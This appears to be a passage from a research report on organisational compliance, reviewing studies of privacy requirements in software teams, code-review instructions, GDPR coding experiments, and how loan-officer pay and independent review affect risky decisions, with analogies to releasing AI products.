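### How a requirement travels to the code

In *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that*, Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues (2024) studied how software developers and privacy experts communicate. These participants kept mentioning people who worked between the two groups, so the researchers added a third group of "team coordinators", such as product owners, project managers and team leads. The final sample had ten people in each group, from 16 countries and with about nine years' experience on average. The researchers recruited all thirty in late 2022 through Upwork, a website for freelancers, although most had full-time jobs.

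Nineteen of the twenty developers and privacy experts said the two groups often had no direct contact. The experts sent their requirements to a coordinator, who passed them on to the developers. All ten coordinators did this, and most had a background in software rather than privacy law.

Horstmann and colleagues describe three versions of the exchange between developers and experts. In the most common one, an outside expert wrote the requirements, handed them over and was no longer available for questions. In another, the developers and the expert wrote comments to each other on a shared document. They met and discussed the product only in the third version.

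The researchers then showed participants sample requirements. One asked for "access control" on a database, which means limiting who can see what. Six of the ten coordinators couldn't tell what to build. They needed to know which users should have access, what those users could do, and whether the limit covered the whole table or only parts of it. A rule to delete data after a fixed period looked simpler, but one coordinator pointed out that a deleted form survives in the backup and returns when someone restores it. A lawyer probably wouldn't think of the backup, so a developer who never speaks to the lawyer has to guess whether the rule covers it.

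Like Waldman's engineers, developers in this study tended to answer questions about privacy by talking about encryption and passwords. This sample was different and more international, so the confusion is less likely to have come from how Waldman chose participants.

Checking whether the team had built what the privacy experts asked for was the weakest step. Eight of the ten experts relied on other employees to tell them, and five said they lacked the technical skill to check for themselves. Five described having no process for verifying it. One said of the requirements, "It's normally just sent out and then that's it". Some of the coordinators and developers did test the product, either by reviewing the code or by creating dummy accounts with different levels of access and trying to open data that each account shouldn't reach. But like the tester of the retailer's chatbot, they could check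 the product only against their own reading of the requirement.

Six experts felt that developers saw them as an obstacle, and one described themselves as "the enemy". Developers complained of vague instructions in legal language and of companies that didn't treat privacy as a priority. Both groups thought that talking earlier and more openly would help. Nine people in the study mentioned an experienced colleague on the development team whom others could ask, which is a cheap, informal version of an embedded specialist.

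The sample could bias these results in either direction. Freelance and part-time developers complained about missing context more often than full-time employees did, so a study of permanent staff might find a smaller gap. But about half of the invited developers declined or didn't reply, and those who agreed to talk about privacy probably care about it more than most. The researchers also recruited individuals rather than companies, so they couldn't compare an expert's and a developer's accounts of the same project.

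Access to an expert may not be enough. In a programming experiment reported in *Sorry for bugging you so much* (2025), developers who contacted experts mostly wanted confirmation that their work complied rather than advice on how to comply.

### Privacy engineers as translators

Some companies now employ privacy engineers, who know enough law to understand a requirement and enough software to turn it into a specification. Between late 2023 and late 2024, Samarin and colleagues interviewed 27 people in the United States who described their work this way. Almost all dealt regularly with legal and product teams. They translated laws into technical tasks, reviewed designs for privacy risks and tried to make privacy visible inside the company. Many stressed that they needed engineering skill. The privacy experts in Horstmann's study lacked that skill and had to take a developer's word for the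 result.

Different companies use the job title for different roles, and the interviewees complained of incentives that conflicted with their work. Almost all said that their employers judged them informally, and they wanted better measures of success. Such measures are hard to devise because problems that were prevented can't be counted.

The work of people who translate legal rules for engineers also depends on what their employers want. *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (2025), a study of how developers use sources on privacy, describes earlier interviews with privacy engineers in large organisations. The engineers helped turn legal rules into technical guidance, but company priorities often limited them to basic compliance. A company that only wants to know whether its engineers carry out the law would still consider that a success.

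For the newest study, *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy?* (2026), Saha, Stäcker and colleagues interviewed 15 developers in Britain and the European Union about keeping software in line with its privacy policy, the public statement of what a company does with data. The developers described several ways they did this, but the researchers conclude that symbolic compliance was an important reason why software and policy drifted apart. That fits Edelman's theory, but one of the study's two research questions was how organisations produce "symbolic rather than substantive alignment". Interviewees who answer such a question will give examples of symbolic alignment, so the study shows that developers recognise the problem but can't show how common it is.

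Saha and colleagues also review research on one way violations can enter a product without anyone misreading a requirement. Developers often add ready-made components from other companies, for example to show advertisements or count visitors. If one of these components collects personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention, the policy becomes false, even though it was accurate when the lawyer wrote it.

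### Looking at the work itself

Researchers can check some of this without relying on anyone's memory. *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* compared the code of 70 Android apps with what their developers had reported in privacy documents and found widespread inconsistencies. Such comparisons find violations that nobody mentioned in an interview, but they cover only released apps, so they can't show how many problems a team caught before release or why the others got through.

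To see why, a researcher has to watch people work. Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey did this in university laboratories, where safety staff had to get scientists to follow environmental, health and safety rules. In *Governing the Gap* (2011), they describe staff who expected daily practice to fall short of the rules and worked to keep the shortfall small. These staff talked openly about the shortfall and asked questions well beyond their formal duties. They listened to conflicting accounts of a problem and worked out arrangements that the scientists could accept. The laboratories stayed close to the rules but never matched them exactly.

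Unlike people who send out a requirement and hear nothing more, the safety staff learned why a scientist had ignored a rule. Horstmann's privacy experts seldom had a chance to learn this from a developer. But working this way also gives safety staff a good deal of discretion. A safety officer who accepts a workaround may have found a better way to prevent an accident, or may have given in to a busy scientist. A specialist embedded in a product team faces the same temptation to give in a week before launch.

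## Controlled experiments with developers and loan officers

Experiments can show how much would change if a company told its engineers about a safety requirement, gave them an expert to ask or paid them differently, because the researchers decide who gets which treatment. Interviews can show where a requirement gets lost, but not how large these effects would be.

### Thirty developers and a health app

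Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, brought 30 professional developers into a laboratory in Germany and paid each €315 for up to five hours of programming. The developers worked on a prototype app that lets patients book doctors' appointments and share their health records. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of ten. The first group's instructions did not mention privacy. The second group's instructions said that the solutions had to comply with privacy law. The third group got the same instructions as the second and could also ask a certified data protection officer questions by chat.

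A first task, repairing the app's backup function, made sure that everyone knew the backup existed. In each of the next three, a developer could easily write something that worked but broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law:

- Deletion: a user wants their account removed. Clearing the live database appears to finish the job, but copies survive in the backups. A lawful solution deletes or anonymises those too.
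- Search: doctors want to look up how earlier patients with a disease were treated. The simplest version shows every doctor every patient's records. A lawful one covers only the doctor's own patients or those who have given permission, or leaves out anything that identifies a patient.
- Advertising: the administrator wants to email advertisements to all users. The app has no record of anyone agreeing to this, so a lawful solution has to add a way to ask for consent and check it.

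| Group | Working solutions, all four tasks | Fully compliant, three privacy tasks | Partly compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of privacy | 28 of 40 | 1 of 30 | 2 |
| Told to comply | 28 of 38 | 3 of 29 | 3 |
| Told to comply, expert available | 30 of 40 | 7 of 30 | 1 |

The second group's totals are lower because the researchers set aside solutions that didn't follow the task.

The article's abstract counts six partly compliant solutions, such as one that removed a user from one backup but not the others, both as compliant "attempts" and as GDPR violations. It therefore reports 17 compliant attempts across the three groups (3, 6 and 8), although only 11 of the 90 solutions fully complied and the other 79 broke the GDPR. The 79 also include tasks that developers never finished, so the figure overstates how many unlawful features would have reached a patient.

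The advertising task had the worst result. Thirteen developers got the emails to work, but none checked for consent. Two others, both with access to the expert, started to build a consent check, but neither finished the rest of the feature. The search task went best, with six fully compliant solutions. The app already had a permission system for health records, and five of the six developers reused it. To comply in the other two tasks, developers would have had to edit old backups or build a consent system from scratch. A ready-made component that follows the rule may therefore improve compliance more than an instruction to follow it, although the tasks differed in other ways too.

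Most of the developers recognised the problems when they talked about them. In interviews after the programming, 28 of the 30 said that patient data shouldn't simply be open to all doctors, and 22 brought up consent for the advertisements. The interviewer had just asked them about privacy, so some may not have thought of it while they were coding, but others clearly had. Ten pointed to something already in the app that they didn't consider their job to fix, and one of them said, "it's already in the project, so it's not my fault".

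### Why most developers didn't ask

Only four of the ten developers with access to the expert used the chat. Three of the ten, including one who had used it, said they hadn't needed help, or at least not with the tasks they had solved. Only one of these three had produced a compliant solution. Two others were afraid of asking too much or didn't know what to ask. One claimed not to have noticed the offer, but the screen recording showed them reading it. Four developers said afterwards that they should have asked more.

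The engineers in Waldman's interviews often didn't know there was anything to ask about. In this experiment, the instructions raised the subject and participants could reach the expert with one click, but most still didn't ask. A company that offers its product teams an adviser "whenever they need one" should expect only a minority of them to ask for help.

The four developers who asked the expert wrote five of their group's seven fully compliant solutions. They chose to ask and may have been more careful to begin with, so the expert shouldn't be credited with all five. One asked whether the deleted user's data also had to be removed from the backups, and later called the answer "kind of obvious". Another just told the expert that they had already removed it.

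Groups of ten are too small to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the expert. One developer in the first group, three in the second and five in the third produced at least one fully compliant solution. If neither treatment had any effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as one against five about 14% of the time, and at least as large as three against five about 65% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The results are weak evidence that the instruction and the expert together helped, and almost no evidence that the expert alone did. Horstmann and colleagues call their study qualitative and don't claim that it applies to developers in general. The study is more convincing as a warning, because even with both kinds of help the developers failed to produce a fully compliant solution 23 times out of 30.

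The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about self-certification. The only developer who was "extremely confident" in their solutions produced no compliant ones. But the two who were "very confident" did best, so confidence had some value as a guide.

Only one participant asked an AI assistant a privacy question, which makes the experiment look dated. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a newer experiment, compared freelance developers told to use no AI tool with those told to use only Google's Gemini. A repeat of the privacy tasks would need a similar comparison.

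### Telling reviewers what to look for

Instruction had a much larger effect in an experiment on code review, in which a developer reads a colleague's changes before they enter the product. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people, most of them software engineers, 160 lines of website registration code with two planted security faults. When a database request failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

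Some reviewers received no special instruction, and others were told to look for security faults. Two further groups got that instruction plus a checklist, one with 22 questions and the other with only the seven relevant to this code. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the planted faults.

| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak method |
|---|---|---|---|
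| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security faults | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 relevant questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a fault, but this is a ratio of odds. The difference in detection rates is smaller but still large, with uninstructed reviewers catching 12% of the faults they were shown and the three instructed groups together catching 54%. Neither checklist made a significant difference beyond the instruction.

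The reviewers' explanations help show why. Many uninstructed reviewers had been looking at other things, such as whether the code was easy to read, and a one-sentence instruction was enough to change that. Most of the instructed reviewers who missed the weak password method said they lacked the knowledge or experience to spot it, which a checklist question does little to supply. The only uninstructed reviewer to find the password in the log worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this mistake.

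Three uninstructed reviewers said that finding such a fault wasn't their responsibility. One assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". The earlier model predicted this kind of reliance on a second check, although nobody had told this reviewer that one existed.

Instruction probably worked better in the experiment than it would in everyday reviews. People who have just read an instruction to look for security faults will look for them, but the same sentence at the top of every review form may lose its effect within weeks. More than two-thirds of the people who opened the link dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

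Earlier trials suggest that instruction can also change how people write code. Braz and colleagues describe two studies in which Alena Naiakshina and co-authors asked 40 computer science students to build a system for storing passwords. Of the 20 who were told to make the system secure, 12 included at least some protection, while none of the 20 who weren't told anything about security stored the passwords securely. A trial with freelance developers also showed a clear improvement.

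The instruction to comply with privacy law probably achieved so little in the health app partly because complying took more work. A code reviewer who notices a fault only has to write a comment, but a developer who thinks of consent has to design and build a way to obtain it in limited time. "Comply with privacy law" is also much vaguer than "store the passwords securely". For an AI product, "follow the AI Act" is similarly vague, while "check whether the chatbot ever claims to be human" is more specific, like the password instruction.

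The evidence on checklists is less settled than this one trial suggests. Braz and colleagues cite a study of HackerOne, a website where outsiders report security faults, which found that outsiders were nearly three times as likely to find a new fault if the developers hadn't followed a security checklist while writing the code. The teams in that study chose whether to use the checklist, so careful teams may have been more likely both to use it and to write safer code. A checklist might also help someone writing code more than it helps a reviewer who already knows what to look for.

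### Faults that don't look like faults

Some violations are hard to catch because the product seems to work. Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested this on applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation, who had to complete a coding task in which it was easy to make a simple error. The error led at random to either an expected or a surprising result. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to detect the error when the result was surprising.

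Many legal violations occur in features that appear to work. The health app's administrator saw confirmation that the advertisements had gone out, and the deleted user had disappeared from the live database. A team that relies on noticing odd behavior would release both features. This is a good reason to design tests around the requirement itself, such as restoring a backup to see whether the deleted user reappears.

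### Reminders and advice for machine-learning engineers

Experiments on people who build AI are scarce, but Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a large one for *Biased Programmers?* (2020). About 400 machine-learning engineers each built a model to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of information found on a job application, and applied it to 20,000 new people. Most of the engineers were on a university training course, where the task was graded homework. The rest were more experienced freelancers.

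One group received representative data. The other three received data with a realistic sampling problem, which the trial's registration, *Biased Programmers?*, describes as a bias against women. Of these three, one got no help, one got a reminder that the data might be biased, and one got the reminder and a short, plain-language paper on how to correct the problem. Because the researchers knew the real test scores, they could measure each model's errors directly.

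The reminder made the models more accurate, mostly by making their errors less scattered. It did little to reduce bias, meaning errors that lean consistently in one direction, even though bias was the subject of the reminder. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced the bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

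Those who understood the paper may have succeeded simply because they were better engineers, so their success is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the result should worry any company that plans to meet a fairness rule by circulating guidance. A manager could record that every engineer had received the reminder and the paper even though the models were no fairer.

Better data improved the results more than either kind of advice did. About a third of the benefit came from engineers with good data working longer and responding more strongly to bonuses. Like the permission system in the health app, better data helped without requiring each engineer to recognise the problem. But someone earlier in the process had to know what good data looked like and pay for it.

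None of these trials tests the annual compliance course that many employees take. Such a course is hard to evaluate because a quiz at the end measures what people remember that day. Training against phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords, is easier to study because an employer can send harmless fakes and count how many employees fall for them. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) is a large study of phishing training inside organisations that examines which parts of the training matter, when to give it and whether to reward employees. An AI company could use the same method by planting a known violation in a test version of a product and recording who reports it.

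### What volume pay does to judgment

Loan officers often have more at stake than the developers in these experiments, who had little to gain from breaking a rule beyond finishing sooner. In Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, 206 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with about ten years' experience, made more than 14,000 decisions on applications for small business loans. The applications were real but old, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. In each session an officer judged six files: four repaid loans, one that had gone bad and one application the lender had refused. The officers didn't know this ratio.

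The researchers randomly assigned a pay scheme for each session. Under the basic scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that had been repaid, 10 for refusing an application and nothing for approving a loan that had gone bad. A volume scheme paid for every approval, whatever happened to the loan. A penalty scheme paid more for approving good loans and deducted money for approving bad ones. The median officer normally earned about 125 rupees an hour, so the pay for a few decisions could matter to them.

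Volume pay raised approvals by about eight percentage points, from 71% under the basic scheme. The officers approved more good loans, but also many more bad ones, and the profit on each approved loan fell by up to 5% of the size of a typical loan. The experiment shows that the officers made worse decisions with the information they had, but it is less clear that they put in less effort. Cole and colleagues say in their introduction that effort was lower on average under volume pay. The officers didn't open significantly fewer sections of each file, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real drop.

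Officers on volume pay also rated the same applications as less risky, giving them scores up to 0.16 standard deviations better than under the basic scheme. The scores didn't affect their pay, and the researchers had told the officers that the staff running the sessions would never review the scores. The officers may have looked less hard for bad signs, wanted their scores to match their decisions, or talked themselves into believing that the loans were safe. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

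In every case, the bank would end up with riskier loans, and its records would make them look safer. This is a serious problem for any review that relies on the frontline team's own risk assessment. At an AI company, a product manager might rate a launch "low risk" on a form for the safety staff partly because a bonus depends on the launch, without intending to deceive anyone.

Pay schemes that look more responsible than volume pay distorted scores the most. According to Cole and colleagues' 2012 draft, scores rose by up to 0.3 standard deviations when officers earned 50 or 100 rupees for each approved loan that was repaid, and nothing otherwise. Officers therefore lost no more by approving a bad loan than by refusing it. A bonus for successful launches has the same structure if nobody loses anything over a harmful one.

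Penalties had the opposite effect. Officers who could lose money were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan, while their overall approval rate barely fell. In this experiment, then, penalties mostly made officers more discerning rather than leading them to refuse every doubtful loan. In some sessions, officers had to pay three rupees for each extra section of a file they read. Even then, they opened about one more section under the penalty scheme than under the basic scheme, compared with an average of four. The bank would have earned roughly $150 to $175 more on each loan approved under the penalty scheme.

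The improvement depended on prompt rewards and penalties. When the researchers delayed them by three months, the extra reading disappeared. In the earlier model, a delay makes the penalty, *L*, seem smaller to the employee. This is discouraging for AI, where a harm may take much longer than three months to come to light and the engineer may have changed jobs by then. A company could instead base rewards and penalties on what it can see at release, such as whether the team ran the required tests and reported the failures.

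Under the volume scheme, officers could earn the most by approving every application without reading it. They still turned down about a fifth, probably because they cared about their reputation or about doing the job properly. Cole and colleagues think such motives would be stronger at work than in the laboratory, where no borrower was waiting for an answer and no bank stood to lose money. But a bonus at work can also be much larger and can come every month.

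### When a bank changed its officers' pay

In 2005, a large American bank tried paying loan officers by volume on real loans. It wanted its small-business loan officers in New England to look for new customers, so it cut the salaries of about half of them by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollar value of new loans, a quarter on their number and a quarter on how quickly the officer decided. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) compares more than 30,000 applications handled by the two groups before and after the change.

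The bank didn't assign officers to the bonus at random, although Agarwal and Ben-David call this a controlled experiment. An earlier merger had left the bank with two computer systems for personnel records, and it introduced the bonus for all the officers on one of them. Officers couldn't switch systems. In 2004, before the change, the two groups had received similar applications and made similar loans, so a hidden difference between them is unlikely to explain the result, though random assignment would have ruled one out more firmly.

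The officers on the new scheme made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger. They made more loans by approving more of the applications they already had. The detailed results show no significant increase in the number or quality of applications, although according to the abstract the officers "did attract new applications". About 17% of their loans were larger than the customer had asked for, compared with about 3.5% in the other group.

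The bonus scheme also led to about one extra default in every hundred loans. In the raw data, 5.2% of the bonus group's loans were at least 90 days overdue within a year, compared with 4.2% of the others, an increase of 24%. In a regression that controls for differences between officers, industries and months, the increase was 1.2 percentage points on a base of 4.3%, or 28%. The abstract of the published version, Agarwal and Ben-David (2018) in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, gives the 24% figure.

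The extra risk wasn't visible in the approved loans' credit scores, which were as good as before, or in a statistical model based on the previous year's loans, which predicted no increase in defaults. But the officers had started giving more weight to credit scores and almost none to their own assessment of the applicant. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that they were ignoring warning signs that don't appear in a credit score, such as doubts raised by an interview. An engineer who has a bad feeling about a model that passed all its tests has the same kind of information, and a bonus for launching gives her a reason to disregard it.

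Two safeguards failed to prevent this. Officers lost the bonus if a later review found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory, but loans that looked fine on paper would have been hard to spot in a document review. Each decision also went through a small committee that included the branch manager. The manager's rewards depended on the success of the branch's credit decisions rather than on the officers' bonuses, but the manager relied on information the officer had gathered. This fits the prediction that a reviewer achieves less when all the information comes from the person under review.

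A third safeguard worked, but only after the loans had gone out. The bank's risk-management staff checked the trial every month, saw more defaults than expected and advised the managers to stop it. The bank returned everyone to a fixed salary in early 2006. It could react within about a year because defaults are easy to count and it knew which officers were on which scheme.

### Using these results in a release

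Suppose the retailer from the earlier example wants to be sure its chatbot admits to being an AI. The code-review experiment suggests telling the tester, at the time of the test, to look for answers in which the chatbot claims to be human. This should work better than a general instruction to follow the law, and it takes almost no effort. But if the tester finds a problem that takes weeks to fix, the team may still not have time to fix it, and the health app example shows that developers tend to choose an unlawful feature when the lawful one requires much more work.

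The retailer shouldn't rely on an expert who waits for questions. It could require the expert to review the product at fixed points in the design, but none of these experiments tested that arrangement or placed a specialist inside a team. The evidence for embedding specialists still comes mainly from interviews and observation.

Pay is harder to fix. If the product manager earns a bonus for launching on time, better instructions and a helpful expert don't remove that incentive, and the manager may rate the risk too low before anyone else sees the rating. The retailer could drop the bonus or give the decision to someone who doesn't receive one. The bank Berg studied gave the decision to a second person when loan applications crossed a set threshold, so that person's effect can be measured.

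## Bank lending records: what an independent reviewer changes

The best evidence on independent reviewers comes from Berg's study of a large European bank, where loan officers paid by volume had to send some mortgage applications to reviewers on a fixed salary. Berg followed 76,372 applications from February 2008 to September 2011 and checked which of the resulting loans defaulted. Review cut defaults by more than half, although the bank's raw figures seem to show the opposite.

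### How the bank sorted its mortgages

The loan officer first collected the applicant's details, including income, living costs, existing debts and the value of the home, and entered them in the bank's system. The software used these to calculate a rating from 1 (safest) to 12 and a loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a share of the home's value. For example, a €190,000 loan on a €200,000 flat has a ratio of 95%.

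These two numbers determined who made the decision. If they were good enough, the loan officer could approve the loan alone. The software rejected the worst applications, fewer than 1%, outright. Applications in between, 11% of those in the study, needed a risk manager's approval.

The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to customers. They read the electronic file and contacted the loan officer by email or phone. Each officer dealt with the same risk manager, who could learn how far to trust that officer. They usually answered within a day or two. Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw and were implicitly committed to accepting a certain share, which kept them from refusing every doubtful application.

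Berg gives examples of the risk managers' decisions. A couple aged 45 wanted to buy an old house that needed refurbishment. They had no money of their own to put in and were paying off two expensive car loans, and their application didn't allow for the cost of the building work. The risk manager refused the loan. In another file, the rent from a flat the applicant already owned was counted twice as income, and the risk manager refused that loan too. But when a young couple on fixed-term contracts applied for €500,000, the risk manager asked for their CVs, saw excellent degrees and good internships, and approved the loan.

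The loan officer could have noticed that the old house needed work, but might have lost a sale by pointing it out, whereas the risk manager lost nothing by doing so.

### Why the raw default rates mislead

Within two years, 2.81% of the loans granted without review had defaulted, compared with 3.18% of the reviewed loans. A loan counted as in default if the borrower was 90 days behind or the bank thought repayment unlikely. An executive who saw only these two figures might conclude that the risk managers were not worth their cost.

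But the bank sent the risk managers its riskier applications. These applicants wanted to borrow 102% of the home's value on average, because some were also financing taxes and fees, while the other applicants wanted 71%. They also had worse ratings. Judging the risk managers therefore requires an estimate of how often the loans they approved or refused would have defaulted if nobody had reviewed them. Berg estimated this in two ways, both using the bank's fixed cut-offs.

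A regression discontinuity design compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. From May 2009, an application to borrow between 90% and 100% of the home's value needed review if its rating was 6, 7 or 8, but not if it was 5 or better. Borrowers rated 5 and 6 are fairly similar, but without review those rated 6 should default slightly more. If they default less, the review is the likely reason.

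Before May 2009, the bank required review only for loans above 100% of the home's value. It then extended the requirement to the group just described and to loans rated 8 that covered between 72% and 90% of the home's value. Defaults would have fallen anyway because the economy was improving, so a difference-in-differences design compares the fall in defaults among newly reviewed loans with the fall among loans whose review rules stayed the same.

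Four of the bank's default rates show how both methods work. They are for loans of between 90% and 100% of the home's value.

| Rating | February 2008 to April 2009 | May 2009 to September 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36%, no review | 4.36%, no review |
| 6 | 14.15%, no review | 2.54%, reviewed |

In the earlier period, borrowers rated 6 defaulted about one and a half times as often as those rated 5. If that ratio had held, 6.6% of them would have defaulted in the later period. Only 2.54% did, which is 61% lower. Comparing 2.54% directly with the 4.36% for borrowers rated 5 would show a difference of only 42%, because the reviewed borrowers were riskier to begin with.

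Berg's own estimates use many more loans and allow for differences between borrowers. The difference-in-differences estimate, based on 31,603 loans, is that review cut the odds of default by almost 60%. The regression discontinuity estimate, based on 4,013 loans, is a cut of about two-thirds. Because defaults are so rare, the percentage fall in the default rate is nearly the same as the fall in the odds. The abstract of the 2015 published version gives the more cautious figure from Berg's working paper, "more than 50%".

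### How far to trust the estimate

Each method has a weakness that the other partly covers. Difference-in-differences would mislead if something else happened to the riskier borrowers in May 2009. Berg found that default rates in both groups had been roughly flat before then, and that the rate among newly reviewed loans then fell suddenly. The comparison across the cut-off doesn't depend on what else happened that month. It would mislead if the bank also used the cut-off for something else, such as setting interest rates, but bank staff assured Berg that it didn't.

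A more serious threat is that loan officers entered the data that decided whether they faced a review. If they changed the data on their worst applications to avoid review, the unreviewed loans would look worse and the reviewers would seem more effective than they were. The bank had kept each officer's first entries, and when Berg sorted the loans by those instead of the final entries, the estimated effect shrank from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. That is still large, but the estimate is less precise. If review had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 8% of the time.

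The reviewers approved four applications in five, but they could still halve the default rate if the fifth they refused was risky enough. Suppose that 5% of the loans would default without review and 2.5% do with it. The refused fifth would then have to default at a rate of 15%, since 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 5%. Berg also arrives at 15%, although the formula in the working paper, which assumes that review stops a third of the loans, gives 10%. The refused loans would have been unprofitable at either rate. The bank expected to recover about 70% of a defaulted loan, so it would have lost roughly 1.5% to 2.3% of the refused loans' value each year, more than its profit margin of about 1%.

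Refusals may not explain the whole effect. In slides from 2014, Berg pointed out that the Church's devil's advocate enforced proper behaviour just by being there, even though the Church rarely rejected a candidate. A loan officer who knows that someone will read the file may drop a hopeless application or prepare the others more carefully. The study can't separate this effect from that of the refusals, but it does show that any hidden harm from control was too small at this bank to cancel the benefit.

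### Different pay or just a second look

Berg attributes the result to the reviewers' different incentives, as the theory of opposed advocates predicts. He found about the same effect for loan officers who had handled many applications in the past year and for those who had handled few. If the result were due to risk managers having more experience, review should have helped inexperienced officers most. The effect also differed little between new applicants and existing customers, whom an officer might want to keep happy.

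These tests are weaker than the main result. The margins of error are wide enough that review might have been twice as effective for one group of officers as for the other. Any careful second reader might also have found the rent that appeared twice. None of the bank's reviewers earned a bonus for volume, so its records don't isolate the effect of pay. The case for paying reviewers differently therefore also depends on the pay experiments and on the volume bonus that Agarwal and Ben-David studied.

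### When the person under review controls the trigger

Before the mortgage study, Berg and two colleagues studied a bank that used a cut-off for loans without a human reviewer. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) describes how the bank's software decided on every consumer loan from the data that the loan officer entered. Officers couldn't overrule the software, but they could change the data and ask for a new rating as often as they liked. They earned a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on the loans they made and not on whether customers repaid. The study covers 242,011 applications, for which officers requested 442,255 ratings.

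One loan shows how some officers changed an applicant's figures until the application passed. In May 2009, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with €23,000 of debts and a monthly income of €1,900. It failed with a rating of 12, because the bank required 11 or better. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then seems to have had second thoughts, withdrew the application and raised the debts to €19,000, and it failed again. The officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

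The bank required a rating of 14 or better until the end of 2008 and 11 or better afterwards. Under the old rule, loan officers requested an average of 2.1 ratings for applications that started at 14 and 3.2 for those that started at 15, just below the cut-off. After the rule changed, the jump in requests occurred between 11 and 12 instead. The bank had left the officers' sales targets unchanged, so they had to make the same number of loans from a smaller pool of eligible customers.

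Some of these changes could have been honest corrections, but default rates suggest that not all of them were. If they had all been honest, loans that needed several attempts should have been as safe as others with the same final rating. Among loans that just passed the old cut-off, 12.2% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1% of the rest. Under the new cut-off, the figures were 10.1% and 7.8%. Further from the cut-off, where officers had little reason to cheat, Berg and colleagues found no significant difference. Defaults were also higher when officers made their changes quickly, and when they reduced a customer's recorded costs or debts, which needed less proof than adding income.

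The published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) reports that the practice was widespread and reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers with poor sales did it more towards the end of the year. As a safeguard, the bank's risk staff already checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, but they did this after the money had gone out, and the bank's official records kept only the last set of data for each application. A little-used system that most loan officers didn't know about had stored every attempt.

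Many companies would sort AI releases in a similar way. A product manager fills in a risk questionnaire, and only products with a high score go to a reviewer. On the retailer's form, the product manager might have to say whether the chatbot "gives customers advice about their legal rights". He first answers yes, because customers will ask about refunds, and sees that this adds a review. He then decides that refunds are really a matter of store policy and changes the answer to no. The new answer isn't an obvious lie, but it means the reviewer never sees the product.

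The banking studies suggest some remedies. The retailer could base the trigger on facts that the product team can't easily change, such as whether the public can use the product or which customer records it can open. It could also save every version of the questionnaire and look for answers that changed just before a product escaped review. Once staff know that versions are saved, however, they may work out which answers avoid review before they open the form. Reviews of a random sample of supposedly low-risk products before release would be harder to avoid.

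Loan officers at the mortgage bank seem to have manipulated their data less. For about nine in ten loans near the cut-off, their first entries were enough to predict whether a review would follow. They probably had less reason to change the data, because a review took only a day or two and usually ended in approval, whereas a loan on the wrong side of the cut-off at the other bank was certain to be rejected. If so, a reviewer who answers quickly and accepts most products also gives teams less reason to hide things.

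### When people write for the reviewer

Review can also change what people tell the reviewer. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) examined 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. Loan officers proposed the ratings, partly by answering questions about each business's management and prospects. For more than three-quarters of the ratings, a credit officer then had to approve or correct the proposal.

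Loan officers proposed better ratings when they knew that a credit officer would review them. The credit officers expected this and marked many of the ratings back down. With more experience, loan officers learned to exaggerate the parts of the rating that a credit officer was least likely to correct. They put no less of their own judgement into the ratings when someone else made the final decision, but they slanted it. Brown and colleagues conclude that the review did not make the ratings more informative.

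This seems to contradict the mortgage study, but the two studies looked at different outcomes. A Swiss credit officer corrected a rating that helped set the terms of a loan, while the European risk manager could stop the loan. Small-business ratings also depend more on impressions that a reviewer can't check from a file. The Swiss comparison is also less reliable. Three of the banks required approval for over 90% of their ratings and two for almost none, so part of the difference between reviewed and unreviewed ratings may come from other differences between the banks. Within a bank, whether a rating needed approval depended on the officer's rank and the amount of money at stake.

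The Swiss result is still a useful warning for release reviews. If the reviewer sees only the product team's summary, the team will learn which claims the reviewer can't verify. It is harder to fool a reviewer who can open the chatbot and try the customer's question.

### A successor as the reviewer

A company can also get an independent check by handing someone's work to a colleague. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied this at a multinational bank in Argentina that lent to small and medium-sized businesses. Each loan officer recommended how much to lend to a business and then rated its risk every month, so a bad rating could make the officer's earlier recommendation look like a mistake.

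The bank's policy was to move each business to a new loan officer after about three years. An officer's relationship with a business that reached its 34th month had a 58% chance of ending within the next three months. Officers could see the change coming, so the researchers could check whether the officers' reports improved as it approached. To separate better reporting from real changes in a business's health, the researchers compared each rating with those that other banks gave the same business in the same month.

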